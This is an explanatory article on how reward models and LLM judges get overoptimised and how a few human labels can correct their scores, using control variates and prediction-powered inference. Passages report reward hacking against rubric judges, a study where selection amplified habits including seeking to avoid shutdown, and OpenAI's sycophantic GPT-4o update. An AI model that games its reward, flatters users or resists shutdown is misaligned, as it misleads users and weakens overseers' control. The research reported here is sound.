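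Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, which may explain its poor result. Nine models are also too few to estimate tau precisely, and the votes show what Arena users liked in 2025, not which responses were correct.

Choosing a better judge helped more than collecting more verdicts. Haiku and Flash-Lite each needed only 25 verdicts to identify the human favourite reliably on 22 of the 23 pairs where people had a clear preference. They were less noisy than individual voters, who needed at least 50 votes on eight of the pairs. Sonnet, Opus and Luna did not reliably match the human result on 6, 8 and 16 pairs respectively, even with the largest samples tested (at most 100 verdicts per pair).

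A second judge also does not reliably reveal the first judge's bias. Haiku and Flash-Lite come from different companies, but they made the same one mistake on those 23 pairs, so their agreement added no information. Requiring Luna to agree with either of them removed most of Luna's wrong conclusions, but left a verdict on only 8 of the 23 pairs. Han and Kim instead recommend using a small set of human judgements to find out which judge suits the task.

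## Can a reward model judge a model trained on its scores, or one newer than itself?

A reward model's score becomes weak evidence of quality once developers have trained a language model to raise that score. Training reinforces whatever scores well, including responses that the reward model overrates, so the score can rise while people see no improvement. A reward model may also misjudge responses from a newer language model, even one that wasn't trained on its scores, because it learned from older models' responses.

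### How optimisation inflates a score

Suppose a response's reward equals its true quality plus a random error. Over ordinary responses, the errors average out to zero. Over the highest-scoring responses they do not, because a response is more likely to score highly if the reward model has overrated it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the size of the effect when quality and error are independent and both follow bell curves. For a response that scores s points above average,

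expected quality above average = s × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error).

If the reward model's errors have the same variance as the responses' true quality, a response that scores two points above average is, on average, only one point better than average. The score therefore doubles the advantage of a response selected for its high score, even though the reward model is unbiased across unselected responses.

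In this case, choosing higher-scoring responses still improves quality, though by less than the scores suggest. But quality can fall if the reward model greatly overrates a rare kind of response. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible responses to one prompt. Two of them each have a probability of 49%. One has a quality of 0.9 and a reward of 0.62, and the other has a quality of 0.6 and a reward of 0.48. The third has a probability of 2%, the lowest quality (0.4) and the highest reward (0.64). When two randomly drawn responses differ, this reward model scores the better one higher 92% of the time. The table shows what happens if a developer draws several responses and keeps the one with the highest reward.

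| Responses drawn | Average reward of the one kept | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 16 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.47 |

Drawing four responses helps because the better ordinary response usually scores higher than the worse one. Among 100 responses, the overrated one appears 87% of the time and gets the highest score whenever it does. The reward keeps rising as more responses are drawn, so it can't be used to detect when quality starts to fall.

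Training can also invalidate an earlier estimate of the reward model's bias. In the running example, a developer who had measured the bias could subtract 9.75 points from A's reported win rate of 64.75%. But suppose further training on the same reward model leads A to write even longer answers, and the reward model then scores A higher on 60% of the prompts where people prefer B, up from 40%. A's reported win rate rises to 73.75%. If people still prefer A on 55% of prompts, the old correction is nine points too small.

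### Human preference rises, then falls

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports an early test with human judges. The researchers trained several versions of a summarisation model against one reward model, varying the strength of training with a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the trained model's choice of words has moved from the original model's. Labellers then compared each version's summaries with summaries written by people. Light training improved the summaries. With heavier training, labellers liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually the reward model's scores were inversely related to human preferences.

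Moderate training did less damage. On pairs of summaries from models trained with human feedback, the study's reward models still agreed with labellers 62% of the time. ROUGE, an older metric that counts overlapping words, fell from about 57% agreement on an ordinary model's summaries to about 50% on these pairs.

Mapping the whole curve would have taken a great many human judgements, so Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised responses against a small reward model and used the gold one to check whether the responses had really improved.

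They tried reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed these curves:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d).

α sets how fast the score rises at first, and β sets how fast the gains shrink. Both depend on the reward model and the method. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, and the curve peaks at d = α/(2β). If α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 responses. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1).

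Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 responses, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models led to higher gold scores, as did more training data, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. A larger language model gained less from training than a smaller one, but its overoptimisation was no worse, and its gold score peaked at nearly the same KL divergence. A KL penalty had only the same effect as stopping training early, although the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

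These curves show how well one reward model can substitute for another. If the gold model and the small ones overrate the same kind of response, the experiment counts that error as real quality. Human preference could therefore peak earlier than the gold score, and the study cannot show how much earlier.

Training without a separate reward model does not avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences. It measured true quality by win rate, with a prompted GPT-4 as the judge.

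### How far can better data delay the decline?

More human comparisons help, but with steeply diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on how much true reward can rise. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of K, the limit grows roughly in proportion to

√(the smaller of ln M and K).

When data is the bottleneck, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the limit by only about 41%. Optimising further without more data adds nothing and risks overoptimisation. The researchers tested the formula with small reward models trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. It fitted well, although a plain logarithm fitted almost as well for the smallest model. A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the preferences in place of people, and the researchers leave testing with human preferences to future work.

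Another approach is to collect new comparisons on the trained model's responses, retrain the reward model and repeat. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that overoptimisation shrank with each round, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds and overoptimisation never disappeared. That study also used a gold reward model.

Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, did use human ratings. They took summaries, translations and stories that several people had rated, gave more weight to the texts with higher scores from a substitute evaluator, and tracked the average human rating. In most tests, one person's ratings served as the substitute, and in one it was GPT-4o, a prompted judge. In the notation above, their predicted gain is

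A × d + B × d²,

which has the same shape as the best-of-n curve. A depends on how closely the substitute's scores follow human ratings overall, and B on how good the top-scoring texts are. Two evaluators with the same correlation can therefore produce different gains. Estimates of A and B from 30% of the texts predicted the gains on the rest better than A alone did.

This method could warn a developer before training starts, but only about very light optimisation. The researchers tested it up to a KL divergence of 0.1, and just keeping the higher-scoring of two responses gives 0.19. When they trained a real model, its gain was about half what their idealised calculation gave, and they measured that gain with a reward model rather than with people.

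### Does a separate evaluator solve the problem?

The usual remedy is to keep a second evaluator out of training and use it only for testing. This helps to the extent that the two evaluators make different mistakes. In the bell-curve example, a response that scored two points above average was really one point better, and the other point was error. Suppose the held-out evaluator makes errors of the same size that have a correlation of r with the first evaluator's errors. It will then overstate the response's quality by r points on average. If r is 0 (unrelated errors), it is right on average. If r is 0.5, it removes half of the inflation, and if r is 1 (identical errors), it removes none.

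In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) show that a held-out evaluator can catch a decline that the training judge misses. They trained language models on medical and scientific questions, using GPT-4o-mini as a prompted judge to check each answer against a list of criteria. Every 20 training steps, GPT-4o-mini and the held-out evaluator, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs at least 20 times as much per token, both graded answers to a separate set of questions. On the medical questions, GPT-4o-mini's score for the 8-billion-parameter model climbed to 72%, but Sonnet's peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell. On the science questions, Sonnet's score fell about 22 points from its peak.

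Sonnet may be a harsher grader, so the gap between the two scores proves little. The change in direction is better evidence, since a fixed bias in either judge would shift its whole curve up or down without making the two curves diverge. Randomly leaving out 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step made the scores fall less, because the model could no longer rely on the same shortcuts. In the 8-billion-parameter science runs, leaving out about half of the criteria cut the decline from 21.5 points to 16.4. No people graded these answers, so the evidence for the decline depends on Sonnet's judgement.

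The remedy fails when both evaluators reward the same flaw. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) planted biases in a training judge, such as favoring answers that praise themselves. In most cases the judge's score kept rising while the score without the planted bias fell or stalled. The researchers suspect that the separate prompted judge they used to compare answers also favored some of the resulting habits.

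Such overlaps are common. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten prompted judges, and higher correlations among the most accurate ones, even from different companies. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give a formula for how many independent judges a panel of J is worth:

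effective number = J / (1 + (J − 1) × average error correlation).

Ten judges with a correlation of 0.21 are worth about 3.5 independent ones. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges from seven model families were worth about two independent ones when classifying how pairs of sentences relate, and the panel did no better than its best member. Hossain and colleagues found that in up to 28% of their comparisons, one system looked significantly better than another until they accounted for shared errors.

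Reward models may overlap even more, since many share a base model or very similar training data. A prompted judge from the same family as the model under test is a poor choice too. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) found that judges from four families favoured their own family's models by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points after correction for quality.

Comparing evaluators with each other cannot reveal an error they all make. If every evaluator overrates a response by two points, the scores are the same as if the evaluators were accurate and the response were two points better. Afrin and Shihab prove this in general and conclude that finding shared errors requires outside evidence, such as an exact check of the answer.

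Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, show how much a judge's error can affect a model trained on its scores. They trained language models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know", with prompted judges supplying the reward. Among the 750 training questions, one strict judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct answers about capitals of former states. The model trained with that judge then refused to answer 98% of the questions about former-state capitals whose answers it had known, none of which had appeared in training. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it answered 94% of those questions correctly.

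This loss did not show up in overall accuracy or the share of refusals, because an equally strict grader with random errors gave similar totals. With a majority vote of five judges, the two models tested still lost 85% and 95% of these capitals. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a much stronger judge, did not cause the loss, and neither did a judge that could see the correct answers. A held-out evaluator is therefore more useful if it has information that the training evaluator lacks, not just a different maker.

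*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checked a training judge against three leading models from different companies, using only their unanimous verdicts. Each of the three agreed with expert graders about as well as expert graders agree with each other, but the researchers still treat the panel as a stronger reference and not as the truth.

A held-out evaluator also becomes less independent as developers use it to choose between models. If a developer scores 20 versions of a model and releases the one with the highest score, they have partly selected for the evaluator's errors, much as private testing on Arena can select for luck.

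### Alignment Tampering: when good answers carry a bias

An evaluator with no bias of its own can still help spread one. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) built a model whose better responses tended to mention AI, particularly when the prompt contained the words "can you", while its poorer responses did not. GPT-4.1, standing in for human labellers, ranked four responses to each of 5,120 prompts, and the researchers paired the best with the worst. Only the preferred response mentioned AI in 41% of the pairs, and only the rejected one did in 0.1%. When people labelled responses in the same way, the figures were 36% and 1.3%.

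When two responses were otherwise similar, GPT-4.1 chose the one without the word "AI" 79% of the time. But a preference label records only which response was chosen, not the reason, and a reward model trained on GPT-4.1's labels gave the higher score to the response mentioning AI in 77% of otherwise similar pairs. Training against that reward model raised the share of responses that mentioned AI from 19% to 100%.

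The researchers then used four independent reward models, all of which gave higher scores to responses without the word when the content was similar. As the number of candidate responses grew, selection with these models also produced more responses that mentioned AI, because those responses were better. A held-out reward model's average score would correctly show that quality had improved but would not show the new habit, which can only be found by testing for it directly. Selection with reward models trained on such data also amplified more harmful habits, including promoting a brand, claiming that one sex is superior and seeking to avoid shutdown.

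Retraining the reward model on new responses suppressed the habit by the fifth round, but the language model's quality then improved more slowly. Hahm and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open question whether the problem arises without deliberate design. A small share of biased data may be enough to cause it, since the habit grew when only 5% of the preference pairs linked it to quality.

### The GPT-4o update

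Human feedback can have the same weakness as a reward model. For example, on 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users, reinforced their anger and doubts, and urged them to act on impulse. The company began to withdraw it on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

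OpenAI had three kinds of evidence before the release:

- Its automatic tests looked good overall, but none of those it used to approve releases measured flattery.
- A small group of users tried the update in a live comparison and appeared to like it.
- Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. Flattery was not on their list of things to check, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style.

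OpenAI gave the users' feedback more weight than the experts' unease and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision. It has since promised to test for flattery and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when user tests look good.

The user test was not fully independent, because it partly relied on the kind of signal OpenAI had used to train the update. OpenAI's live comparisons draw on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with direct preferences and usage. Testing with new users did not solve this, because people tend to like flattery, and a larger test would only have measured their approval more precisely. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI's first statement, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

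OpenAI's account is limited evidence, because the company published no test results and described its explanation as an early assessment. It also made several changes in the same update, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the new reward contributed.

### Judging newer models

A reward model can also become less accurate as language models change, because newer models may write in unfamiliar styles or make subtler mistakes than those in the responses it learned from.

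Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, measured this for generative judges, which are language models trained to compare two responses and write a verdict. In their main experiments, the judges compared one correct and one incorrect response from the same model to difficult mathematics problems with known answers. They did not test reward models that output a score, or human preferences.

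The researchers sorted the models that wrote the responses into two groups. The weak group, a stand-in for older models, solved 17% to 26% of the problems, and the strong group solved 42% to 50%. They trained three language models as judges with each of three methods, giving nine judges for each group's responses. A judge got credit only if it chose the correct response in both orders.

| Comparison | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
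|---|---|
| Judge trained on weak responses, tested on strong instead of weak ones | −6.2 to −0.9 |
| Judge trained on strong instead of weak responses, tested on strong ones | +0.3 to +7.6 |
| Judge trained on strong instead of weak responses, tested on weak ones | −3.3 to +2.1 |
| Either kind of judge, tested on new instead of familiar questions | −10.2 to +0.6 |

All nine judges trained on weak models' responses did worse on strong models' responses, but outdated training did not cause all of that loss. Strong models' mistakes may be harder to spot. One judge lost 4.1 points on strong responses and regained only 0.3 when trained on strong responses instead, while another lost 5.5 points and gained 7.0. The gain from retraining is therefore a better measure of the effect of outdated training than the original drop.

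The two groups also differ more in strength than in age. The strong group includes a model from September 2024 and the weak group includes one from October 2024, and some of the strong models are much larger. The results may therefore reflect the models' strength more than their age.

New questions often caused larger losses than new models did. A developer who introduces both should expect the losses to add up, though the study did not measure the combined effect.

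A developer can update an old judge instead of training a new one from scratch. When the researchers continued training three of the old judges on strong responses, the judges' losses on such responses shrank from 1.6–5.5 points to 0.4–2.9 points. For two of the three, this worked almost as well as training a new judge on strong responses alone. The updated judges also remained fairly accurate on weak responses, so a developer can use one to rescore old and new models on the same scale.

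A judge that isn't updated may understate the progress of newer models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used each judge model's own answers as the key for grading other models. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same provider, and underrated models more accurate than itself. This pattern narrows the measured gap between an old model and a better new one. The paper recommends measuring the error separately for each pairing of judge and model, using questions with known answers.

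Nobody has shown that these figures apply to reward models that predict human preferences. The public Skywork reward model matched fewer Arena votes in DualEval than in the older PPE, possibly because it had become outdated, but the two tests also used different prompts. To separate these causes, researchers would need to collect human votes on old and new models' responses to the same prompts.

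## How can a few human judgements correct many reward-model scores?

If people judge a random sample of the responses that a reward model has scored, a developer can use their judgements to remove the reward model's bias from the average score. The quality of the reward model then affects only how precise the corrected average is. Developers have also tried to remove bias without collecting new human judgements, usually by adjusting for length, but this can make the scores worse if people value some of what longer responses add.

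### Adjusting for length without new labels

AlpacaEval 2 is a benchmark in which a prompted judge compares a model's responses with those of a fixed reference model. It reports a length-controlled win rate. As *Reference-Grounded Data Curation for Instruction-Following Thai-English Machine Translation* (2026) explains, the calculation starts by fitting this formula to the judge's verdicts:

P(model wins) = σ(a × tanh(length difference) + b × prompt difficulty + c).

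Here σ turns any number into a probability, as in the Bradley–Terry model, and tanh limits the influence of very large differences in length. Setting the length difference to zero and averaging over the prompts gives the win rate the model would have if its responses were as long as the reference model's.

That differs from the share of actual responses people prefer. In the running example, suppose people prefer model A only because its longer answers contain more useful detail. At equal lengths A would win 50% of the time, so a perfect length adjustment would give 50%. But people prefer A's actual answers on 55% of prompts, so the adjustment would replace an error of almost 10 points in A's favour with an error of 5 points against it.

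The coefficient a measures how the verdicts change with length for any reason, so both useful detail and padding raise it. To find the bias, a developer has to compare the judge's preference for length with people's. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) compared the two for several prompted judges. GPT-4o-mini favoured longer responses by 11.3 points more than people did, while Phi-4-mini favoured them by 2.0 points less and would need the opposite adjustment, if any.

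Human preferences for length are also hard to interpret. Yang and colleagues tested pairs of legal documents in which the better one was almost always longer. When they reversed the lengths and asked the same evaluators to judge again, the better document's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. The drop could reflect a preference for length itself, the value of what the longer documents contained, or both.

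*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng et al., 2026) proves that collecting more verdicts from a judge does not separate its bias from real differences in quality when each response has its own unknown quality. Suppose a prompted judge treats a long response as one point better than a short one on the Bradley–Terry scale. The long response may really be one point better, or the two may be equally good and the judge adds a one-point bonus for length. Both explanations predict the same probability for every comparison. When the researchers collected 26 times as many real verdicts, they gained no information about the size of the bonus.

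A correction without labels therefore has to assume an answer, usually that length is unrelated to quality. The table shows what happened when Xu and colleagues corrected for length on three datasets. (On LLMBar they also corrected for formatting.)

| Dataset | Source of the correct answers | Measure | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, "Neighbor" pairs | People | Agreement on pairs | 58% | 86% |
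| LLMBar, "Manual" pairs | People | Agreement on pairs | 63% | 80% |
| LLMBar, natural pairs | People | Agreement on pairs | 94% | 93% |
| SummEval summaries | People | Share of the best items found | 52% | 43% |
| Nectar answers | GPT-4 rankings | Share of the best items found | 58% | 52% |

The first two rows contain pairs whose creators deliberately made the worse response look more attractive. On SummEval, people gave longer summaries higher scores, so the correction removed real information about quality. The same happened on Nectar, where GPT-4 ranked detailed responses higher. The comparison is uneven because the researchers fitted the LLMBar correction to the human answers, while the SummEval and Nectar corrections used no labels.

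In simulations, the correction helped less as the correlation between length and quality rose, and it became harmful once that correlation reached between 0.22 and 0.60, depending on the set-up. A developer cannot measure that correlation without trusted judgements of quality. These experiments used prompted judges, but a reward model's scores are ambiguous in the same way, because a high score for a long response may reflect its quality or its length.

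Order bias is easier to correct than length bias. A developer can show a prompted judge each pair in both orders, because swapping the responses does not change which is better. (A reward model that scores each response separately has no order bias.) Xu and colleagues applied the same idea to length by writing each set of facts twice, once tersely and once with added clauses that contained no information. Any preference between the two versions had to be bias, so this design revealed the size of the length bonus. However, it measures the judge's response to empty padding, which may differ from its response to the extra length in real answers.

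Their other remedy is to test the correction on a few trusted judgements and use it only if the corrected ranking matches them at least as well as the uncorrected one. With 10 or more judgements, no harmful correction passed the test in 6,000 trials at each sample size, but a helpful correction passed only 59% of the time with 40 judgements. If the judgements come from people and cover a random sample of the responses under evaluation, a developer can use them to correct the average score directly, without deciding which features cause the bias.

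### Scoring everything and labelling a sample

The direct correction uses a control variate, a cheap measurement whose known average helps to reduce the random error in an expensive one. To estimate how often people prefer model A to model B, a developer takes three steps:

1. The reward model scores both responses to every prompt. Let s be 1 if A's response scores higher and 0 if B's does, and let S be the average of s over all the prompts.
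2. People judge a random sample of the prompts. Let h be 1 if they prefer A, 0 if they prefer B and 0.5 for a tie. The averages over the sample are h̄ for people and s̄ for the reward model.
3. The developer calculates

estimate = h̄ − α(s̄ − S).

The difference s̄ − S shows how unusual the sample is. If the reward model picks A more often in the sample than overall, the sample probably contains too many prompts that suit A. The developer therefore lowers the human win rate by an amount that depends on α.

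The estimate is unbiased for any α fixed in advance. Random sampling gives every prompt the same chance of selection, so the average of s̄ over all the samples the developer might have drawn is exactly S, and the correction averages zero. The average of h̄ is the true win rate, so the average of the estimate is too. This holds even if the reward model is inaccurate. If it overrates A by 10 points over all prompts, it also overrates A by that much on average across samples, and the two errors cancel.

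The choice of α does affect the variance. Each labelled prompt contributes h − α(s − S) to the estimate, and the variance of that quantity is

Var(h) − 2α Cov(h, s) + α² Var(s).

The covariance, Cov(h, s), is positive when people and the reward model tend to prefer A on the same prompts. The middle term is the benefit of using the scores, and the last term is the noise they add. As a function of α the expression is a parabola, and its slope, −2Cov(h, s) + 2α Var(s), is zero at its lowest point. The best value is therefore

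α = Cov(h, s) / Var(s).

Putting this back into the variance gives Var(h) − Cov(h, s)²/Var(s). Since ρ² = Cov(h, s)²/(Var(h) × Var(s)), the result is

lowest variance = (1 − ρ²) × Var(h).

The fraction of human labels saved is therefore ρ², if the developer scores far more prompts than people judge. If the scores are unrelated to human preferences, the best α is zero and the estimate is the human average. Any α between zero and twice the best value makes the estimate less noisy than the human average alone, and any α outside that range makes it noisier.

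In practice the developer estimates α from the same human judgements, which introduces a slight bias. Zhou, Song and Zanette (2025) tested this on real votes in *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* and found the bias negligible.

The sampling matters more, because people have to judge a random sample of the same prompts and responses that the reward model scored. If they judge only the easiest prompts, or responses from last year's model, s̄ no longer equals S on average and the guarantee fails. A developer can sample some prompts more often than others, but then has to reweight the results.

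### The running example

People prefer A on 55% of the 10,000 prompts, the reward model picks A on 64.75%, and both pick A on 46.75%. The covariance of their choices is 0.4675 − 0.55 × 0.6475, or about 0.111, and the variance of the reward model's choices is 0.6475 × 0.3525, or about 0.228. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives α ≈ 0.49, and ρ² is about 0.22.

Suppose people judge 600 prompts chosen at random. They prefer A on 342 of them, or 57%, and the reward model picks A on 402, or 67%. The estimate is

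0.57 − 0.49 × (0.67 − 0.6475) ≈ 0.559.

The reward model picks A 2.25 percentage points more often in the sample than overall, so the developer subtracts about 1.1 points from the human figure. In this sample, that brings the figure closer to the true 55%. In another sample the correction might move it further away, but it helps on average, lowering the standard error from 2.0 points to 1.8. Without the reward model, the developer would need about 760 human judgements to match that.

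The method removes a bias of almost 10 points but reduces the random error by only about a tenth, so the precision of the estimate still depends mostly on the number of human judgements.

### Prediction-powered inference and the scale of the scores

In *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018) used control variates to evaluate language systems, and believed they were the first to do so. They used older text metrics, not reward models, and people rated single outputs instead of choosing between two. The gains were modest. In one comparison, each human judgement combined with the metric's scores was worth 1.03 judgements without them, a saving of about 3% in human labels. A better metric raised the figure to 1.16, a saving of about 14%.

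Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which dates from 2023, uses the same idea. The original version starts with the average automatic score and subtracts the average error found in the labelled sample:

estimate = S − (s̄ − h̄).

Rearranging the terms gives the control-variate formula with α = 1. A later version, PPI++, chooses α to minimise the variance. PPI usually averages the scores of unlabelled responses only, which changes the best α slightly but not the resulting estimate. Survey statisticians were using equivalent formulas by the 1970s, as van der Laan and van der Laan (2026) point out in *"Calibeating" Prediction-Powered Inference*.

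In the running example, the original PPI gives 0.6475 − (0.67 − 0.57) = 0.5475. This happens to be closer to the truth than 0.559, but its standard error is about 2.1 points, slightly larger than the 2.0 points from human judgements alone, because the original PPI uses α = 1, just over twice the best value.

Setting α to 1 increases error far more with raw rewards, whose scale is arbitrary. Van der Laan and van der Laan tested this on the human votes in Frick and colleagues' PPE benchmark, using its published evaluator scores. With 100 labels, the human average had a mean squared error of 0.0014, or a typical error of about 4 percentage points. The original PPI with unadjusted scores had a mean squared error of 0.495, or a typical error of about 70 points. The Skywork and Athene reward models were among the evaluators that reduced accuracy the most.

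Fitting a straight line from the scores to the human labels solved this problem, and has nearly the same effect as choosing the best α. It gave a lower mean squared error than human labels alone, by 2.4% on the human votes and 9.8% on PPE's questions with correct answers. Fitting a flexible curve can help when the relationship is not a straight line, but it needs more labels. In simulations with 20 labels, one such method produced confidence intervals that contained the true value just 81% to 87% of the time.

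A developer who compares many models may also need more than one α, because an evaluator can be informative about one pair of models and useless for another. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) therefore gives each pair its own weight, with smaller weights where the prompted judge is inaccurate.

### How much did it help on real votes?

Zhou and colleagues tested control variates on human comparisons from Chatbot Arena (about 33,000 votes on 20 models) and MT-bench (about 3,360 judgements of six models). They measured the saving on each pair of models with at least 100 human judgements, which left 121 pairs from Arena and 14 from MT-bench, and averaged the results.

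They used three reward models, with 2 billion or 8 billion parameters, and GPT-4 as a prompted judge. For each reward-model comparison, they put the two rewards into the Bradley–Terry formula and used the resulting probability. Unlike a simple win or loss, this probability keeps information about how large the gap was.

They also tuned two of the reward models on existing human votes. To simulate the arrival of a new model, they held out every comparison involving one language model, tuned the reward model on the rest, and tested it only on the held-out comparisons. They repeated this for each language model.

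| Evaluator | Type | Saving on Chatbot Arena | Saving on MT-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-2B | Reward model | 10.6% | 5.7% |
| GRM-2B, tuned | Reward model | 17.1% | 10.9% |
| Skywork-8B | Reward model | 8.3% | 7.5% |
| Skywork-8B, tuned | Reward model | 24.8% | 12.6% |
| ArmoRM-8B | Reward model | 12.2% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4 | Prompted judge | 12.2% | 11.9% |

Without tuning, the best reward model matched GPT-4 on Arena. Tuning raised Skywork's saving there from 8.3% to 24.8%, but helped less on MT-bench, which has about a tenth as many judgements to learn from. The Arena savings correspond to correlations with individual votes of about 0.29 before tuning and about 0.5 after.

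The researchers calculated these savings from the data as ρ², then checked whether the estimates became that much more precise. For each pair of models, they treated the average of all the human judgements as the truth and repeated the evaluation 1,000 times with different random samples. The mean squared error fell almost exactly as ρ² predicted. A developer can therefore estimate ρ² from a small pilot sample and decide whether the scores are worth using. With few labels, random error makes this estimate rough.

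Scores used alone had high error for every evaluator, including GPT-4 and the tuned Skywork model, while the combined method's error approached zero as the number of human judgements grew. A reward model that is too biased to replace people can therefore still reduce their work by a quarter.

The researchers also replaced the human judges with GPT-4 and used the reward models to reduce the number of GPT-4 calls. On Arena, GRM-2B saved 22.8% of the calls, about twice the share of human votes it saved. This suggests that GPT-4's verdicts are easier to predict than people's, so a study that uses a prompted judge as its standard may overstate how many human judgements the method would save.

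The language models in both datasets date from 2023 and varied widely in quality. Tuning also used votes from the same source as the test. A developer whose users differ from Arena's voters would need comparisons from its own users to expect a similar gain.

### Inverting the evaluator's error rates

A different method uses the human sample to estimate how often the evaluator makes each kind of error. In the running example, the reward model agrees with people on 85% of the prompts where they prefer A, which is its sensitivity, and on 60% of those where they prefer B, which is its specificity. If w is A's true win rate, the average score is

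S = sensitivity × w + (1 − specificity) × (1 − w).

The first part counts the wins for A that the reward model recognises, and the second counts the wins for B that it wrongly gives to A. Solving for w gives

w = (S + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Medical researchers use this formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator (1978), to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) proposed it for prompted judges. With the true error rates, it gives the right answer in the running example: (0.6475 + 0.60 − 1)/(0.85 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.2475/0.45 = 0.55.

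But the developer has to estimate those rates. Suppose the sample of 600 gives a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 57%, which fits the counts above. The formula gives a win rate of 0.2175/0.42, or about 51.8%. An error of three points in the specificity has therefore caused an error of more than three points in the win rate. The table compares the methods on this sample.

| Method | Estimate (true value 55%) | Standard error (points) | Bias (points) |
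|---|---|---|---|
| Human judgements only | 57.0% | 2.0 | 0 |
| Reward-model scores only | 64.75% | 0.5 | 9.75 |
| Original PPI (α = 1) | 54.75% | 2.1 | 0 |
| Control variate (α = 0.49) | 55.9% | 1.8 | 0 |
| Inverted error rates | 51.8% | 3.7 | Close to 0 |

Inverting the error rates gives a much less precise estimate than using the human judgements alone. It uses the 600 judgements only to estimate the reward model's error rates and discards the direct finding that people preferred A on 57% of the sample.

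Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that in large samples even the original PPI has lower variance than this method unless the evaluator is perfect. They also show that a method can model error rates and still be as precise as PPI++ in large samples, by using maximum likelihood to find the win rate and error rates that best fit both the human judgements and the scores.

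They then tested the methods on Arena votes for three pairs of models, using GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as prompted judges. Each pair had between 414 and 494 votes, and the researchers treated a random 10% as the human sample. The 90% confidence intervals from inverted error rates averaged 76 to 96 points wide, so they ruled out few possible win rates. Those from PPI++ averaged 27 to 30 points. Intervals from the judges' uncorrected verdicts never contained the true win rate in three of the six combinations of judge and model pair.

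PPI++ was the better correction, but the test does not show that it beat human judgement alone. The usual formula gives a 90% interval about 24 to 26 points wide for a plain average of 41 to 49 votes. The judges were weak here, and with a sample this small their verdicts could help little.

The error-rate formula becomes unstable when its denominator is small. In the running example the denominator is 0.45, so the formula multiplies any error in the average score by 2.2. On one of Chen and colleagues' pairs, GPT-5.2 had a sensitivity of 64% and a specificity of 50%, which makes the denominator 0.14 and the multiplier about 7. If the evaluator chooses at random, the denominator is zero and the formula is undefined.

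The method also fails when the human sample contains too few examples of one outcome. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a prompted judge checked whether recommended titles appeared in a catalogue. On one dataset, only three of the human labels were for titles outside the catalogue, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

A corrected estimate can look plausible but be too uncertain to use. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), the correction reduced the measured difference between two experimental conditions from 11.3 points to 3.2. That was only slightly closer to the reference value of 7.0, which came from a language model's ratings. The interval for the corrected difference ran from −14.6 to +19.7 points.

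An evaluator's error rates are attractive mainly because a developer might measure them once and reuse them for later models without new human judgements. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that this requires the evaluator to make errors at the same rates on every model. Han and Kim's results make that assumption doubtful, because the prompted judges they tested favoured some providers' models and underrated others.

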